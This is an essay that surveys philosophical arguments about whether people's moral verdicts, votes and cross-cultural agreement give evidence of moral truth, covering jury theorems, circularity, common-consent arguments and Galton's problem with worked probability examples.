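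Similar reasoning applies to self-interest. Sherman reports that McGrath, responding to the philosopher Nathan King, accepted that abolitionists had good reason to think money from the slave trade distorted their opponents' judgment. Sherman admits that we have no independent check showing that financial interests make moral views less accurate. But they distort many other kinds of views, so we can infer that they probably distort moral views too. Sinhababu's argument about pleasure uses the same kind of inference, but less convincingly.

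McGrath then asked whether one side in any *current* controversy depends so clearly on bias, false information or bad arguments. Sherman tentatively argues that many supporters of same-sex marriage and of equality between men and women can claim an advantage over their opponents today. Those opponents would no doubt make similar accusations, and each accusation would need its own evidence.

Some of the conditions are also moral claims. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count favouritism towards family and friends as a bias. This is sensible for a surgeon allocating kidneys, but moral philosophers dispute whether we owe more to our own children than to strangers. If we trust only judges who give their children no special weight, we have already assumed an answer to that question.

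Training and time to reflect don't show that a judge is reliable either. Singer proposes that moral experts reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, are well informed about the facts and have time to think. McGrath objects that an attentive undergraduate could meet these criteria after an introductory course, and that philosophy professors who easily meet them still contradict one another. Cholbi argues that the conditions for moral expertise depend on moral theory, which suggests that people with different theories may have to look for different experts.

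### Agreed cases as an answer key

Another approach is to test judges on cases whose answers nobody seriously disputes. Killoren discusses an example of McGrath's in which Ann thinks abortion is abhorrent in most circumstances and Beth thinks it is usually permissible. They agree that slavery is abhorrent, that it is wrong to hurt people for amusement, and that there is always some reason not to lie. McGrath thinks this agreement gives Ann a reason to regard Beth as about as likely as she is to be right about the hard questions.

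This test assumes that the agreed answers are correct and that success on easy cases predicts success on hard ones. Even if both assumptions hold, it does little to distinguish between two decent judges. Suppose a good judge of hard cases gets 99% of easy cases right and a poor one gets 97%. The good judge has a 0.82 probability of a perfect score on 20 easy cases and the poor one has a 0.54 probability, so a perfect score gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The test is much better at identifying someone who thinks it is fine to hurt people for fun.

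An answer key for the easy questions sets a minimum for a judge's reliability, which agreement among judges alone can't. If 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions are easy and Rosa gets all 60 right, her reliability on the whole list is at least 60%. If she answers the other 40 at chance level, it is about 80%. But we get this minimum only by accepting 60 moral answers in advance. People in a society that took slavery for granted might have treated "slavery is permissible" as one of the easy answers, and an abolitionist would have lost marks for disagreeing.

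McGrath has suggested a personal version of the test. If Eric has often disagreed with Rosa and has usually come to accept her view after further thought, he might reasonably expect her to be right about the questions they still dispute. The test checks Rosa's answers against Eric's later judgment. This is better than trusting whoever agrees with him now, because Rosa's record comes from questions where he thought she was wrong. However, a charismatic preacher who changed Eric's mind just as often would have the same record.

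Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath whether utilitarians have this kind of record on a larger scale. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on the treatment of animals, and John Stuart Mill on the rights of women. McGrath agreed that this record counts in favour of utilitarianism, but said we would need to compare it with the records of Kantians and others. A fair comparison would also include causes that utilitarians supported and most of us now reject.

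### Is intuition better than tossing a coin?

Killoren sets a much lower standard than expertise. In his example, Jeb and Matt both want to do the right thing. Jeb considers the facts and then does what seems right to him, while Matt tosses a coin. Killoren asks whether there is good reason to think that Jeb's method is no better than Matt's.

Killoren assumes that there are moral truths that don't depend on our intuitions, and that our intuitions are our only source of information about them. Being more reliable than a coin toss is a low standard, but it can still matter. If a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, we shouldn't believe that the next toss will be heads, but we should bet on heads.

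Contradictions alone can't show that intuition does worse than a coin flip on yes-or-no questions, because the highest average accuracy consistent with them is never below 50%. It would be exactly 50% only if people split evenly on every question, which they don't.

Some philosophers look for evidence in the way the mind produces intuitions. Joshua Greene's brain-imaging research suggests that people respond more emotionally to pushing a man off a bridge than to diverting a trolley. Singer thinks this may explain away the different verdicts on the two cases. One argument for his view is that an emotional reaction doesn't make an act wrong. Killoren replies that a thermometer doesn't make a room hot, but we can still use it to tell the temperature.

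A better argument is that emotions often mislead us. Many people are disgusted by the sight of open-heart surgery, although it isn't wrong. But Killoren says the sight disgusts him without making the surgery seem wrong, whereas pushing the man does seem wrong. The two reactions must differ, and that difference might make one of them a guide to the truth.

He expects any other mechanism that psychologists discover to raise the same difficulty. That mechanism will produce the verdicts that seem right to us, so we won't catch it producing verdicts that seem absurd. Learning that a malevolent demon controlled our intuitions would be alarming, but only because we assume that the demon knows the moral truth and wants to hide it from us.

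Killoren gives a similar reply to Sharon Street, who argues that natural selection favoured moral attitudes because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, not because they were true. He says this may take away a reason to trust intuition, but it doesn't give us a reason to think intuition is no more accurate than a coin toss. The same facts might explain both our intuitions and the moral truth. For example, if cooperation helped our ancestors to survive and is also usually right, intuitions in favour of cooperation will usually be right.

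Killoren's argument is convincing, because reliability is a relation between verdicts and the truth, and a description of how the mind produces verdicts covers only the verdicts. But the argument doesn't help Jeb much. Suppose we have no idea whether intuition tends to be right or wrong, so we think a reliability of 0.7 is exactly as likely as 0.3, and likewise for every other pair that sums to 1. Our expected reliability is then 1/2, and Jeb's intuition has a likelihood ratio of 1, just like Matt's coin.

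Killoren accepts that his argument doesn't vindicate intuition. To give Jeb's verdicts any weight, we need a positive reason to think that his reliability is above 1/2. Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, points out that every account of how we learn moral truths, including accounts based on perception or other people's word, faces the same challenge of explaining why the source is reliable.

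| Method | What it can lower | What it can raise | Moral premise it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for contradictions | The highest possible average reliability, though never below 50% on yes-or-no questions | The lowest possible average, though never above 50% | The two verdicts can't both be right |
| Checking the same process on non-moral questions | Trust in processes that fail elsewhere | Trust in processes that succeed elsewhere | None directly, but it assumes the process is as reliable about morality |
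| Examining the judging conditions | Trust in hasty, ignorant or self-interested verdicts | Trust in better-placed judges relative to others | Which influences are distortions, such as whether favouring one's family is a bias |
| Testing judges on agreed cases | The estimated reliability of judges who fail | The lowest possible reliability on the whole list | The agreed answers are right |
| Counting how often others come round to a judge's view | Trust in judges whose views people later abandon | Trust in judges whose views people later adopt | People's later moral views are usually better than their earlier ones |
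| Studying how the mind produces intuitions | Trust that rested on a mistaken account of where intuitions come from | Nothing by itself | Needs a view about what makes acts right or wrong before it can show whether the mechanism tracks it |

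## Is the claim that people judge better than chance itself a moral claim?

Nearly every way of checking a moral judge without an answer key uses a moral premise somewhere. That suggests an argument against the whole project of inferring moral truth from people's verdicts:

1. More than one account of the right answers fits the same verdicts. To choose between the accounts, every method needs an outside assumption, usually that the judges do better than chance.
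2. On moral questions, the evidence for that assumption includes moral judgments.
3. So nobody can use these methods to discover moral truths without already accepting some.

Even if the argument is sound, the methods could still give true answers. But someone who doubts people's moral judgment in general would have no reason to believe those answers.

### What a vote leaves open

Suppose 60% of a large electorate say that eating meat is wrong. The voters' reliability, meaning their chance of judging correctly, could be about 0.6, in which case eating meat is wrong, or about 0.4, in which case it isn't. Counting more votes doesn't show which figure is right.

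Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, think choosing between those two figures is still easier than deciding in the abstract whether people beat chance. They discuss a "principle of charity", under which we suppose that our fellow citizens are more often right than wrong unless we have a special reason for suspicion. Someone who accepts this principle will find a 70–30 vote more persuasive than a 51–49 vote, because a reliability of 0.3 is hard to believe, while 0.49 is about as believable as 0.51.

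We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much of a vote's persuasive force comes from charitable assumptions about the voters. Suppose we think the two answers equally likely before the vote and expect voters' reliability on such questions to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A charitable observer centres the curve on 0.55, slightly better than chance, while a suspicious one centres it on 0.45.

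| Vote | Probability that the majority is right (charitable) | Probability that the majority is right (suspicious) |
|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 52% | 48% |
| 60–40 | 73% | 27% |
| 70–30 | 88% | 12% |
| 90–10 | 98% | 2% |

The two observers see the same votes, and a landslide makes each of them surer of the opposite conclusion.

The other methods leave a similar gap. Annotator models fit the votes equally well if every answer is reversed and the reliable judges are treated as unreliable. The surprisingly popular rule works only if the judges already know how people would vote if each answer were right. Disagreements between judges put limits on their average reliability, but on yes-or-no questions they can never show that it is above one half.

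For a single question, assuming that people judge better than chance is as strong as assuming the conclusion. Once 60% of voters have condemned eating meat, they beat chance on that question if and only if eating meat is wrong. Across a long list of questions the assumption is weaker, because people can beat chance on the list and still be mistaken about meat. It doesn't condemn or permit any particular act, but it is a moral claim in the sense that a nihilist would have to reject it, and anyone who accepts it and then learns how people voted is committed to many moral conclusions.

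### Could people do worse than a coin?

In a 2018 book, Goodin and Spiekermann argue that the assumption that people judge better than chance is a modest one. They reason that people with no information would vote at random, and that anyone who takes an interest or happens to pick up something relevant should do slightly better. In a passage that Schamberger quotes, they write that it is "hard to see how people, in general, would be worse than random".

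Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that a person can easily do worse than a coin flip. People have systematic views, and a bad system of views can make them wrong nearly every time. He would not be surprised if a systematically racist or sexist population did worse than a coin flip on political questions involving race or sex.

Goodin and Spiekermann hope that giving every adult a vote reduces the influence of prejudice by making the electorate more diverse. Schamberger replies that biases cancel only if roughly equal numbers of people lean each way. If prejudice makes 30% of voters always wrong on some issue and 10% always right, and the other 60% are right 60% of the time, average reliability is 0.10 + 0.36 = 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

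Estlund's argument is the more convincing one. Ignorance alone would leave people right half the time, and any other influence could make them more or less accurate, so we need a reason to think that the influences towards the truth are stronger. On many factual questions we have one, because mistakes have consequences that people notice. On moral questions, if we say that sympathy pushes people towards the truth and racism pushes them away from it, we are already making a moral judgment. Estlund's example convinces us because we already believe that racism is wrong, so it depends on a moral judgment as much as his opponents' optimism does.

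A good record on factual questions can be non-moral evidence that people judge moral questions better than chance, but only if the record carries over to morality. Evidence for better-than-chance moral judgment always needs some premise that links it to moral truth.

### What counts as chance?

It is also unclear what counts as chance, because that depends on how we divide the options. Suppose an act is *merely permitted*, meaning neither forbidden nor required. Tom calls it merely permitted with probability 0.4, forbidden with 0.3 and required with 0.3. If we count all three options, chance is 1/3 and Tom beats it. If we count only two, merely permitted or not, chance is 1/2 and he doesn't.

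| Question | Chance level | Tom's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Is it forbidden, merely permitted or required? | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| Is it merely permitted or not? | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Is it forbidden or not? | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If 1,001 independent judges were like Tom, "merely permitted" would almost always get the most votes of the three answers. If we instead asked them whether the act was merely permitted or not, a majority would almost always say that it wasn't, even though neither their opinions nor the right answer had changed.

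Goodin and Estlund suggest a way to compare votes with different numbers of options. If one answer gets 12% of the vote and ten others get 8% each, we can imagine eliminating the losers one at a time and dividing their supporters among the remaining answers in the same proportions, until the last two answers split the vote 60–40. By this method, Tom's 0.4 and 0.3 become 0.57 and 0.43 in a contest between "merely permitted" and either rival.

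That works when we remove options, but not when we merge or split them. Suppose we split Tom's 0.4 for "permitted" equally between "permitted but unkind", which is the right answer, and "permitted and harmless". He now chooses the right answer with probability 0.2, below the chance level of 0.25 and below the 0.3 he gives to "forbidden". So anyone who says that people beat chance on moral questions has to specify the possible answers. An analyst who asks only whether an act is wrong has decided to ignore differences among acts that aren't wrong, which is partly a moral decision.

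### Do parliaments disagree too much?

Schamberger's argument against combining moral realism with the jury theorem doesn't assume which moral answers are right. On a realist view, moral facts don't change from year to year or from country to country. If the theorem's conditions held, 600 independent legislators with an average reliability of 0.55 would reach the correct decision more than 99% of the time, so two such parliaments could disagree on at most about 2% of the questions they both faced. But some parliaments have legalised same-sex marriage, euthanasia and certain drugs while others have refused, and majority opinion within a country keeps changing. He concludes that either legislators are not better than chance on average or some other condition of the theorem fails.

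One of the five objections Schamberger considers is that democracies may disagree less than dictatorships do, and so could still be the most reliable form of government. He grants that democracies probably agree more, but says their decisions vary far more than realism and the theorem together would allow.

Another is that democracies are young and may be converging on the truth. Same-sex marriage is the best example, because the number of countries that allow it was growing when he wrote and no parliament had repealed its own law. But he finds little convergence on welfare or market regulation, where policy swings with changes of government. He adds that countries can converge on a mistake, and gives the recent spread of restrictions on immigration and asylum as a likely example. This example does rely on a moral judgment, which he supports by saying that most political philosophers presumably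 share it.

He thinks the strongest objection is that the right law may depend on local circumstances. A utilitarian could hold that a religious country should give its churches more money than a secular country should. He accepts this, but notes that utilitarians who write about abortion, euthanasia or same-sex marriage rarely recommend opposite laws for different countries. He then imagines that the British parliament and the US Congress permanently swap places, and that the members first get to know their new countries well. He expects the British politicians to raise spending on health care and shorten prison sentences in the US, and the Americans to do the reverse in Britain. If so, the countries' circumstances don't explain most of the difference between their laws.

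A related objection is that people's acceptance of the laws they live under is valuable, which gives politicians a reason to adopt popular laws. Schamberger thinks that this can justify small differences between countries, but that wide acceptance can't make an unjust law correct. If one country permits euthanasia and another punishes it, he thinks one of them has a bad law. Finally, politicians may vote for whatever gets them re-elected. They then either violate the theorem's requirement of sincere voting or use local opinion as their standard of correctness, which is no longer realism.

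These replies are mostly convincing, but the argument is narrower than it may seem, as Schamberger partly acknowledges. He disputes the general claim that real democracies are very likely to be right. He doesn't deny that legislators in some countries beat chance, or that most politicians everywhere vote correctly on some subjects. He also leaves room for a form of realism in which moral facts are extremely sensitive to local conditions, and he says his argument isn't meant to be decisive.

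The disagreement between parliaments is also more likely to reflect a failure of independence than a failure of competence. Suppose a country's press, parties and traditions favour the right answer on 80% of issues, where each legislator is right with probability 0.7, and mislead everyone on the other 20%, where the probability is 0.3. The average legislator is then right 62% of the time, and a large parliament about 80% of the time. If a second country is the same except that its influences are unrelated to the first country's, the two parliaments will disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of issues. Frequent disagreement is therefore compatible with moral realism and with legislators who judge better than chance. The imaginary swap supports this explanation, because it suggests that politicians take their national outlook with them.

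Parliaments are also an unfavourable sample for measuring how well people judge moral questions. Goodin and Estlund note that an issue usually comes to a vote because there is a good case on both sides, so legislators spend little time on the moral questions that nearly everyone would get right.

### Choosing the judges and the questions

An analyst makes other moral choices before any calculation starts, including who counts as a judge. In Estlund's theory of democracy, a justification for political authority must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, and the view that one's own race has a right to rule others is disqualified. Estlund is asking whose objections can defeat such a justification, but someone who assembles a moral panel must similarly decide whose verdicts are evidence of moral truth. Suppose 55 of 100 people say that a town may keep a minority out of its swimming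 pool, and 20 of those 55 believe that their race should rule. If we exclude the 20, a majority of 45 to 35 says that the town may not. Most of us would want to exclude them because we judge their beliefs to be morally wrong, and that judgment is closely related to the question we asked the panel.

Small differences in trust can have the same effect. Metcalf (2018), in *An Epistemic-Virtue Solution to Some Peer Disagreements in Philosophy*, points out that slightly changing our confidence in each member of a large group greatly changes our confidence in the group. Suppose 100 independent judges call an act wrong and 100 call it not wrong. If we give the first group a reliability of 0.52 and the second 0.51, the odds are about 55 to 1 that the act is wrong. Metcalf uses this effect to defend moral realism, arguing that considerations of epistemic and moral virtue justify trusting realists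 slightly more than other philosophers. Anyone who follows him needs a view about which traits are moral virtues, and a one-percentage-point difference in assumed reliability based on that view can outweigh everything else in the data.

Whether people beat chance also depends on which questions they are asked. They may do worse than chance on disputed questions but still beat it on a list that includes many easy ones, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun. As when testing judges on agreed cases, we can count the easy questions in people's favour only if we already accept the usual answers to them.

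Analysts also decide which influences count as bias. Goodin and Estlund imagine an electorate that is 90% white and 10% black, in which 90% of voters take one side on a racially charged issue. They would suspect that people were voting by race rather than tracking the truth with 90% accuracy. The suspicion is reasonable, but it leaves open how to weigh the votes. We could discount both groups' votes, or we could give black voters' votes more weight because we think their experience of discrimination helps them understand it better.

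### How bad is the circle?

One reply to the circularity argument is that perception has the same problem. We can't show that eyesight is reliable without using our senses, yet it would be silly to stop trusting our eyes. Killoren extends the comparison by modelling moral intuition as a kind of perception. If Rosa sees a man kick a dog for fun, she recognises natural facts such as the dog's pain and the man's amusement. On his Fork Model, those facts both produce her intuition that the act is wrong and make it wrong. Her intuition can then be a response to the moral truth even if wrongness itself doesn't cause anything.

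Killoren claims only that intuition could work in this way. A bigot's intuitions also respond to natural facts, such as the colour of someone's skin. The model fits Rosa but not the bigot because cruelty makes an act wrong and skin colour doesn't, and we need moral judgment to say so. The comparison with perception is still a good answer to someone who demands a defence of moral judgment that uses no moral judgment, since few of our abilities could be defended without using them. But we can use one sense to catch another's mistakes, and moral judges get much less feedback of that kind.

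Another reply is that the circularity is minor, because a weak assumption can support strong conclusions. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* defends voting in this way: if voters in a large electorate are on average slightly better than chance at picking the better of two policies, the majority is very likely to pick it. Similarly, knowing that one judge beats chance can be enough to choose between an annotator model's two solutions, which fit the judgments equally well but assign opposite labels.

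This is a strong reply when one assumption covers many questions, but that requires each judge's reliability to be fairly constant across them. The reply is weaker for a single large vote. A majority of 10,001 independent voters is right about 98% of the time if their reliability is 0.51, and about 2% of the time if it is 0.49. To rely on the result, we would need to know people's moral reliability to within about a percentage point, which nobody does. Even if people are slightly better than chance, the right answer may not be likely to win. List calculates that if 1,001 voters each choose the right one of three answers with probability 0.34 and each wrong one with probability 0.33, the right answer comes out ahead only 49% of the time.

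A third reply is that we can adopt the assumption provisionally and see whether the results are consistent. Logic can rule out the most extreme possibility, that people are wrong about everything. In the earlier example about meat, Eric accepted A (it causes animals serious suffering), rejected B (causing such suffering for a meal is wrong) and so rejected "A and B". Those three verdicts can't all be mistaken, because if A is false, then "A and B" is false too and he is right to reject it. Reversing every verdict on questions linked in this way usually produces contradictions, so we can sometimes exclude the mirror-image solution without any moral assumption.

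But Eric could easily be right about A and wrong about the other two. His beliefs would be consistent, and so would those of a whole society that agreed with him. An opponent might point out that he also thinks it wrong to cause a dog the same suffering for a meal, which is hard to reconcile with his view of pigs. He could then restore consistency either by condemning both practices or by accepting both.

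## Is widespread moral agreement evidence of moral truth?

A whole society could share Eric's consistent beliefs about animals and still be mistaken. It would be more surprising if nearly every society made the same mistake, and for centuries some philosophers have treated agreement across humanity as evidence of truth. According to the encyclopedia entry *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God*, the English theologian Richard Hooker appealed to the common agreement of humankind to support his view that we can immediately see that certain moral principles bind us.

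Most people who used widespread agreement as evidence of truth wanted to show that God exists. Seneca wrote that no nation was so lawless as to deny the gods. John Locke replied that travellers had found whole nations with no notion of God, and that a universal idea needn't be innate, since everyone also has an idea of heat.

John Stuart Mill's criticism is the most useful one for morality. He accepted a presumption in favour of widely held opinions, but thought we could rebut it by finding a real or possible cause of an opinion's popularity other than its truth. He also called other people's opinions "second-hand evidence" and thought they should only prompt a thinker to look for the reasons behind them.

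In *Consensus Gentium*, Kelly (2011) argues that Mill underrated second-hand evidence. Even people who have examined all the reasons can misjudge them, so it helps to know what others concluded. If nine people independently get the same answer to a calculation and you get another, you have probably made a mistake, even if you are the best mathematician of the ten. Matheson points out in *The Common Consent Argument* that someone who believes an act is wrong only on another person's word doesn't understand why it is wrong. This is a drawback of deferring on moral questions, but the other person's belief can still be evidence that the act is wrong.

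### From God to morality

Kelly treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which a belief's popularity is a good reason to accept it only if its truth is part of the best explanation of that popularity. Someone who has framed a butler for a crime learns nothing from everyone's belief that the butler is guilty, because he knows what caused it. Matheson gives the argument three premises: the belief is widespread, its truth would explain this well, and no available rival explains it better. The conclusion is that the belief is true.

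As with belief in God, we may find widespread agreement about morality, but it shrinks as the claims become more specific. Braddock (2023), in *Resuscitating the Common Consent Argument for Theism*, estimates that about 90% of people believe in a "High God", a supreme being who created or governs everything. He chooses this broad description because fewer people believe in a God who is perfectly good and all-powerful. Nearly everyone may agree that it is good to help one's family, but they agree less about whether a judge should favour her son.

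The second step is harder to apply to morality. Braddock argues that a loving God would want people to know him, so we should expect widespread belief if such a God exists. This reasoning doesn't carry over to moral facts, which have no desires. Matheson suggests that the truth of "being kind is good" is plausibly the best explanation of why so many people believe it, but this explanation requires some account of how people detect moral truths, such as Killoren's Fork Model.

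Braddock also defends a general principle that widespread belief is evidence of truth, partly by listing widespread beliefs that are true, such as that the earth has one moon and that killing children is generally wrong. The second example helps show that popular moral beliefs tend to be true only if we already trust our own judgment that killing children is generally wrong. Braddock himself notes that strong majorities once accepted slavery.

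Linda Zagzebski's version of the argument starts from self-trust. As Warman and De Brasi summarize it in *Religious Belief and the Wisdom of Crowds*, we are entitled to trust our own faculties until we find a reason not to, and other people have the same faculties, so we should extend the same trust to them. This transfers well to morality, because people already rely on their own moral judgment and can't easily say why someone else's deserves no trust at all. However, Warman and De Brasi also report Dobrzeniecki's reply that we can trust others on a subject only as far as we are entitled to trust ourselves on it. Zagzebski's argument therefore won't help someone who doubts that people can judge moral questions at all.

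### How much does agreement prove?

Braddock's second argument is that widespread belief in a High God would be more surprising if there were no God than if there were one. If so, the belief's popularity has a likelihood ratio above 1, and we can ask what the ratio is for the popularity of a moral belief.

Suppose the probability that nearly everyone believes we should help our relatives is 0.95 if the belief is true and 0.90 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so learning that nearly everyone agrees should raise a person's confidence in the belief from 50% to only about 51%. Counting the billions of people who agree adds no further evidence, because the two probabilities already describe agreement on that scale.

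| Chance of near-universal belief if true | Chance if false | Confidence after learning of the agreement, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 40% |

To treat agreement as strong evidence for a belief, we need to show that people probably wouldn't have agreed on it if it were false. In the last row, agreement is evidence against the belief, because people would be more likely to agree on it if it were false than if it were true.

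Kelly points out that a plausible rival explanation can remove most of the support that agreement gives a belief, even if nobody has shown that the explanation is correct. Suppose that without the rival we would be in the third row, with a ratio of 19. Then someone suggests a mechanism that would make the belief nearly universal with probability 0.95 whether or not it was true, and we think there is a 50% chance that the mechanism exists. The chance of agreement if the belief is false rises to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, which puts us in the second row.

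Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. If ten people independently calculate that an answer is 138, a shared mistake is unlikely because there are so many wrong numbers. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of being right, and the other 40% is spread evenly over 40 wrong numbers. Each person is then 60 times as likely to answer 138 if it is right as if one of the other numbers is right. On a yes-or-no moral question, the ratio for a judge who is right 60% of the time is only 1.5, because everyone who errs gives the same wrong answer.

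Agreement is also better evidence when the belief is inconvenient for those who hold it. The theologian G. H. Joyce argued that people crave freedom and resent having a master, so only reason could have convinced nearly all of them that God exists. Moral rules are inconvenient too, but we all gain when other people follow them, so it isn't surprising that a rule against theft is popular. It would have been stronger evidence if slaveholders everywhere had condemned slavery while they were profiting from it.

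Kelly and Matheson both give some weight to a belief's persistence, because even people who learned the belief from their parents have a lifetime to reject it. This is reasonable for beliefs that people are free to question. But acceptance of slavery persisted for thousands of years, partly because the people best placed to object had no power, so persistence alone can't be strong evidence that a belief is true.

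### What do societies agree about?

The best-known recent survey is by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* They started from game theory, the mathematical study of how people's choices affect one another, and identified seven kinds of behaviour that help people to cooperate:

- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours and injuries
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
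- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting prior possession

They then searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, drawing on over 600 sources according to Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*. Every moral evaluation of these behaviours in the accounts was positive. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world. They concluded that the seven are "plausible candidates for universal moral rules". Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry later extended the survey to 256 societies, using software to search the accounts for words associated with the seven values, and again found most of them in most societies.

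These results make it hard to claim that moral codes vary without limit. But a broad statement like "societies agree that reciprocity is good" can obscure important differences. Curry and his colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity, and there is less agreement in the earlier surveys they cite than the headline findings suggest.

| What earlier surveys found | Societies |
|---|---|
| Foragers favour helping kin | 10 of 10 |
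| Loyalty to the local community is moderate to especially high | 77 of 83 |
| Loyalty to the wider society is moderate to especially high | 60 of 84 |
| Custom prescribes revenge | 48 of 80 |
| People see vengeance by a kin group as legitimate | 90 of 168 |
| Foragers see cheating as morally deviant | 5 of 10 |

Some of the gaps may exist only because an anthropologist didn't mention the subject. But the figures on vengeance suggest real disagreement about when to retaliate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar disagreement within the United States. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attribute certain kinds of violence among white people in the American South to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. They trace this culture to settlers from herding regions, where a reputation for retaliating protected a family's cattle. Northerners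 and Southerners could both say that people should answer a wrong but disagree about whether an insult justifies a punch.

People who share values still rank them differently. An earlier study listed in Curry and colleagues' supplement surveyed students and teachers in 20 countries and found that values such as benevolence and tradition were close to universal, but that communal societies gave tradition more importance, while other societies gave more to self-direction. Many moral disputes are about which of two accepted values should give way.

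The theory also predicts that people will condemn cooperation when it undermines some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. This exception is reasonable, but it makes counterexamples harder to find, because a researcher can often describe a condemned act of loyalty as a threat to larger cooperation.

The uniformity is itself a reason for some suspicion. Warman and De Brasi discuss the "paradox of unanimity": a leader who wins 100% of the vote has probably rigged the election, since even a popular leader would lose a few votes to dissent or spoiled ballots. Ethnographies can be misleadingly uniform without any fraud, because an anthropologist writing down a society's rules may leave out the people who reject them. Counting each society as one judge also hides any disagreement within it, such as between masters and servants or between men and women.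 And it is easier to detect with a word search that an author discussed loyalty or theft than to find out what the people being studied thought about it.

### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting and later studied the ox-weighing competition, asked how many of the societies were independent cases, since some might have copied a custom from their neighbours and others inherited it from the same ancestors. Anthropologists still call this *Galton's problem*. It is the same independence problem that arises in jury theorems, but with societies instead of people.

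Suppose a society that works out a rule for itself adopts it with probability 0.8 if the rule is morally right and 0.6 if it isn't. If sixty societies have the rule but some inherited or borrowed it without reconsidering it, only its independent origins count as evidence that it is right.

| Separate origins among the 60 societies | Odds that the rule is right, from even odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
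| 60 | about 31 million to 1 | over 99.99% |
| 20 | about 315 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 6 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |

Researchers reduce the influence of shared culture by choosing societies that are far apart and speak unrelated languages. The seven values are also about equally common in every region, which makes it unlikely that they all spread recently from one place. But people in all 60 societies inherited similar emotions and face similar problems, so if human nature leads people towards a false moral belief, a more careful sample of societies will show the same error.

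Kelly and Braddock disagree on a related question about belief in God. Braddock cites evidence that people are naturally disposed to believe in powerful supernatural agents, and concludes that such beliefs arise independently in different cultures. Kelly argues that, other things being equal, agreement is better evidence if people acquire the belief from experience, because evolution may have favoured an inborn belief for reasons unrelated to truth. For moral beliefs, Kelly's point seems more important than Braddock's. An inborn disposition can explain why societies agree without contact, but it is also a common cause of their beliefs.

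### Three readings of the same agreement

Philosophers and scientists have drawn conflicting conclusions from moral agreement.

| Reading | Why societies agree | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | People can recognise moral truths | Agreement on rules that bring no advantage to the people who accept them |
| Evolutionary | The rules help people to cooperate | Agreement that is strong where cooperation pays and weak where it doesn't |
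| Sauer's argument | Moral facts don't exist independently of our minds, because if they did we would agree less | A reason to think that independent moral facts would be hard to discover |

Realists often appeal to agreement that has grown over time. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan, 2019) discusses two such arguments. Michael Smith thinks that moral argument tends to produce agreement and that moral truth best explains this. Michael Huemer argues that societies have moved towards liberal values for centuries because liberalism is correct. His examples include the abolition of slavery and the decline of torture.

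Hassan accepts the trend for the sake of argument, but objects that people can converge for reasons other than good arguments. They may find a speaker charming or, like participants in the conformity experiments, fear standing out. A conquering state can also deprive a minority of the resources that sustain its moral views. Hassan concludes that realists need a detailed history of why people changed their minds.

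This is a good objection, and it suggests what such a history should look for. If people in unconnected countries gave up slavery after hearing arguments against it, even though doing so harmed their own interests, the truth of those arguments would become a better explanation of their agreement. If most of them gave it up because a foreign navy blocked the trade, their later agreement would be little evidence of moral truth.

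The evolutionary explanation relies less on history. Relatives who help one another leave more descendants, and groups whose members trust one another can achieve things that others can't. People would therefore probably come to approve of helping relatives and keeping bargains whether or not there were moral truths. This is the kind of rival explanation that Mill asked for, and it moves the likelihood ratio towards 1.

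Explaining moral agreement by the benefits of cooperation doesn't show that the shared beliefs are false, since cooperation may also usually be right, as Killoren suggested. But in Curry and colleagues' account, the logic that favours keeping promises also favours deferring to stronger rivals and dividing resources in proportion to bargaining power. Someone who accepts only the first as a moral guide is using their own moral judgment to choose among them.

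A better test is whether people agree on how to treat those who can't repay them, such as animals or people in the distant future. Cooperation between humans gives little reason to expect agreement there, so if isolated societies did agree, the truth of their view would be a more plausible explanation. But the treatment of animals is a standard example of moral disagreement. Hassan mentions that animal rights movements have gained support in recent decades, which fits the realist reading, but these movements have grown in societies that are in constant contact. Agreement is therefore most common on questions where evolution can explain it without moral truth.

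Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, argues against moral realism from agreement rather than from disagreement, as is usual. He claims that if moral facts were independent of our minds, we would expect a lot of disagreement about them, and that since we find little, there are no such facts. A blog post with the same title, *The Argument from Agreement* (2020), replies that realism by itself predicts neither agreement nor disagreement, since it is only the view that moral facts exist whatever we think.

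The reply is right about realism alone, but realists usually add a claim about how easily we can learn the moral facts. Suppose near-agreement on basic rules has probability 0.9 if moral facts are easy to learn, 0.2 if they are hard to learn, and 0.8 if there are no moral facts and people merely need to cooperate. A realist who thinks easy and hard equally likely gives agreement a probability of 0.55, so agreement lowers the probability of realism from 50% to about 41%. A realist who is 90% sure that basic moral facts are easy to learn gives agreement a probability of 0.83, so it makes almost no difference.

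Sauer's argument therefore works only against realists who think that even basic moral truths are hard to find. His claim that there is little moral disagreement is also disputable, because people still argue about abortion, euthanasia and eating meat. Realism is compatible with a mixture of agreement and disagreement because, as Enoch explains in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, it requires only that some moral truths are objective.

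### Must disagreement count against?

Huemer accepts that if centuries of debate had produced no convergence in ethics, we would have reason to doubt that there are objective ethical facts. Likewise, if learning that nearly everyone holds a particular belief would make it more probable, probability theory requires that learning they don't would make it less probable.

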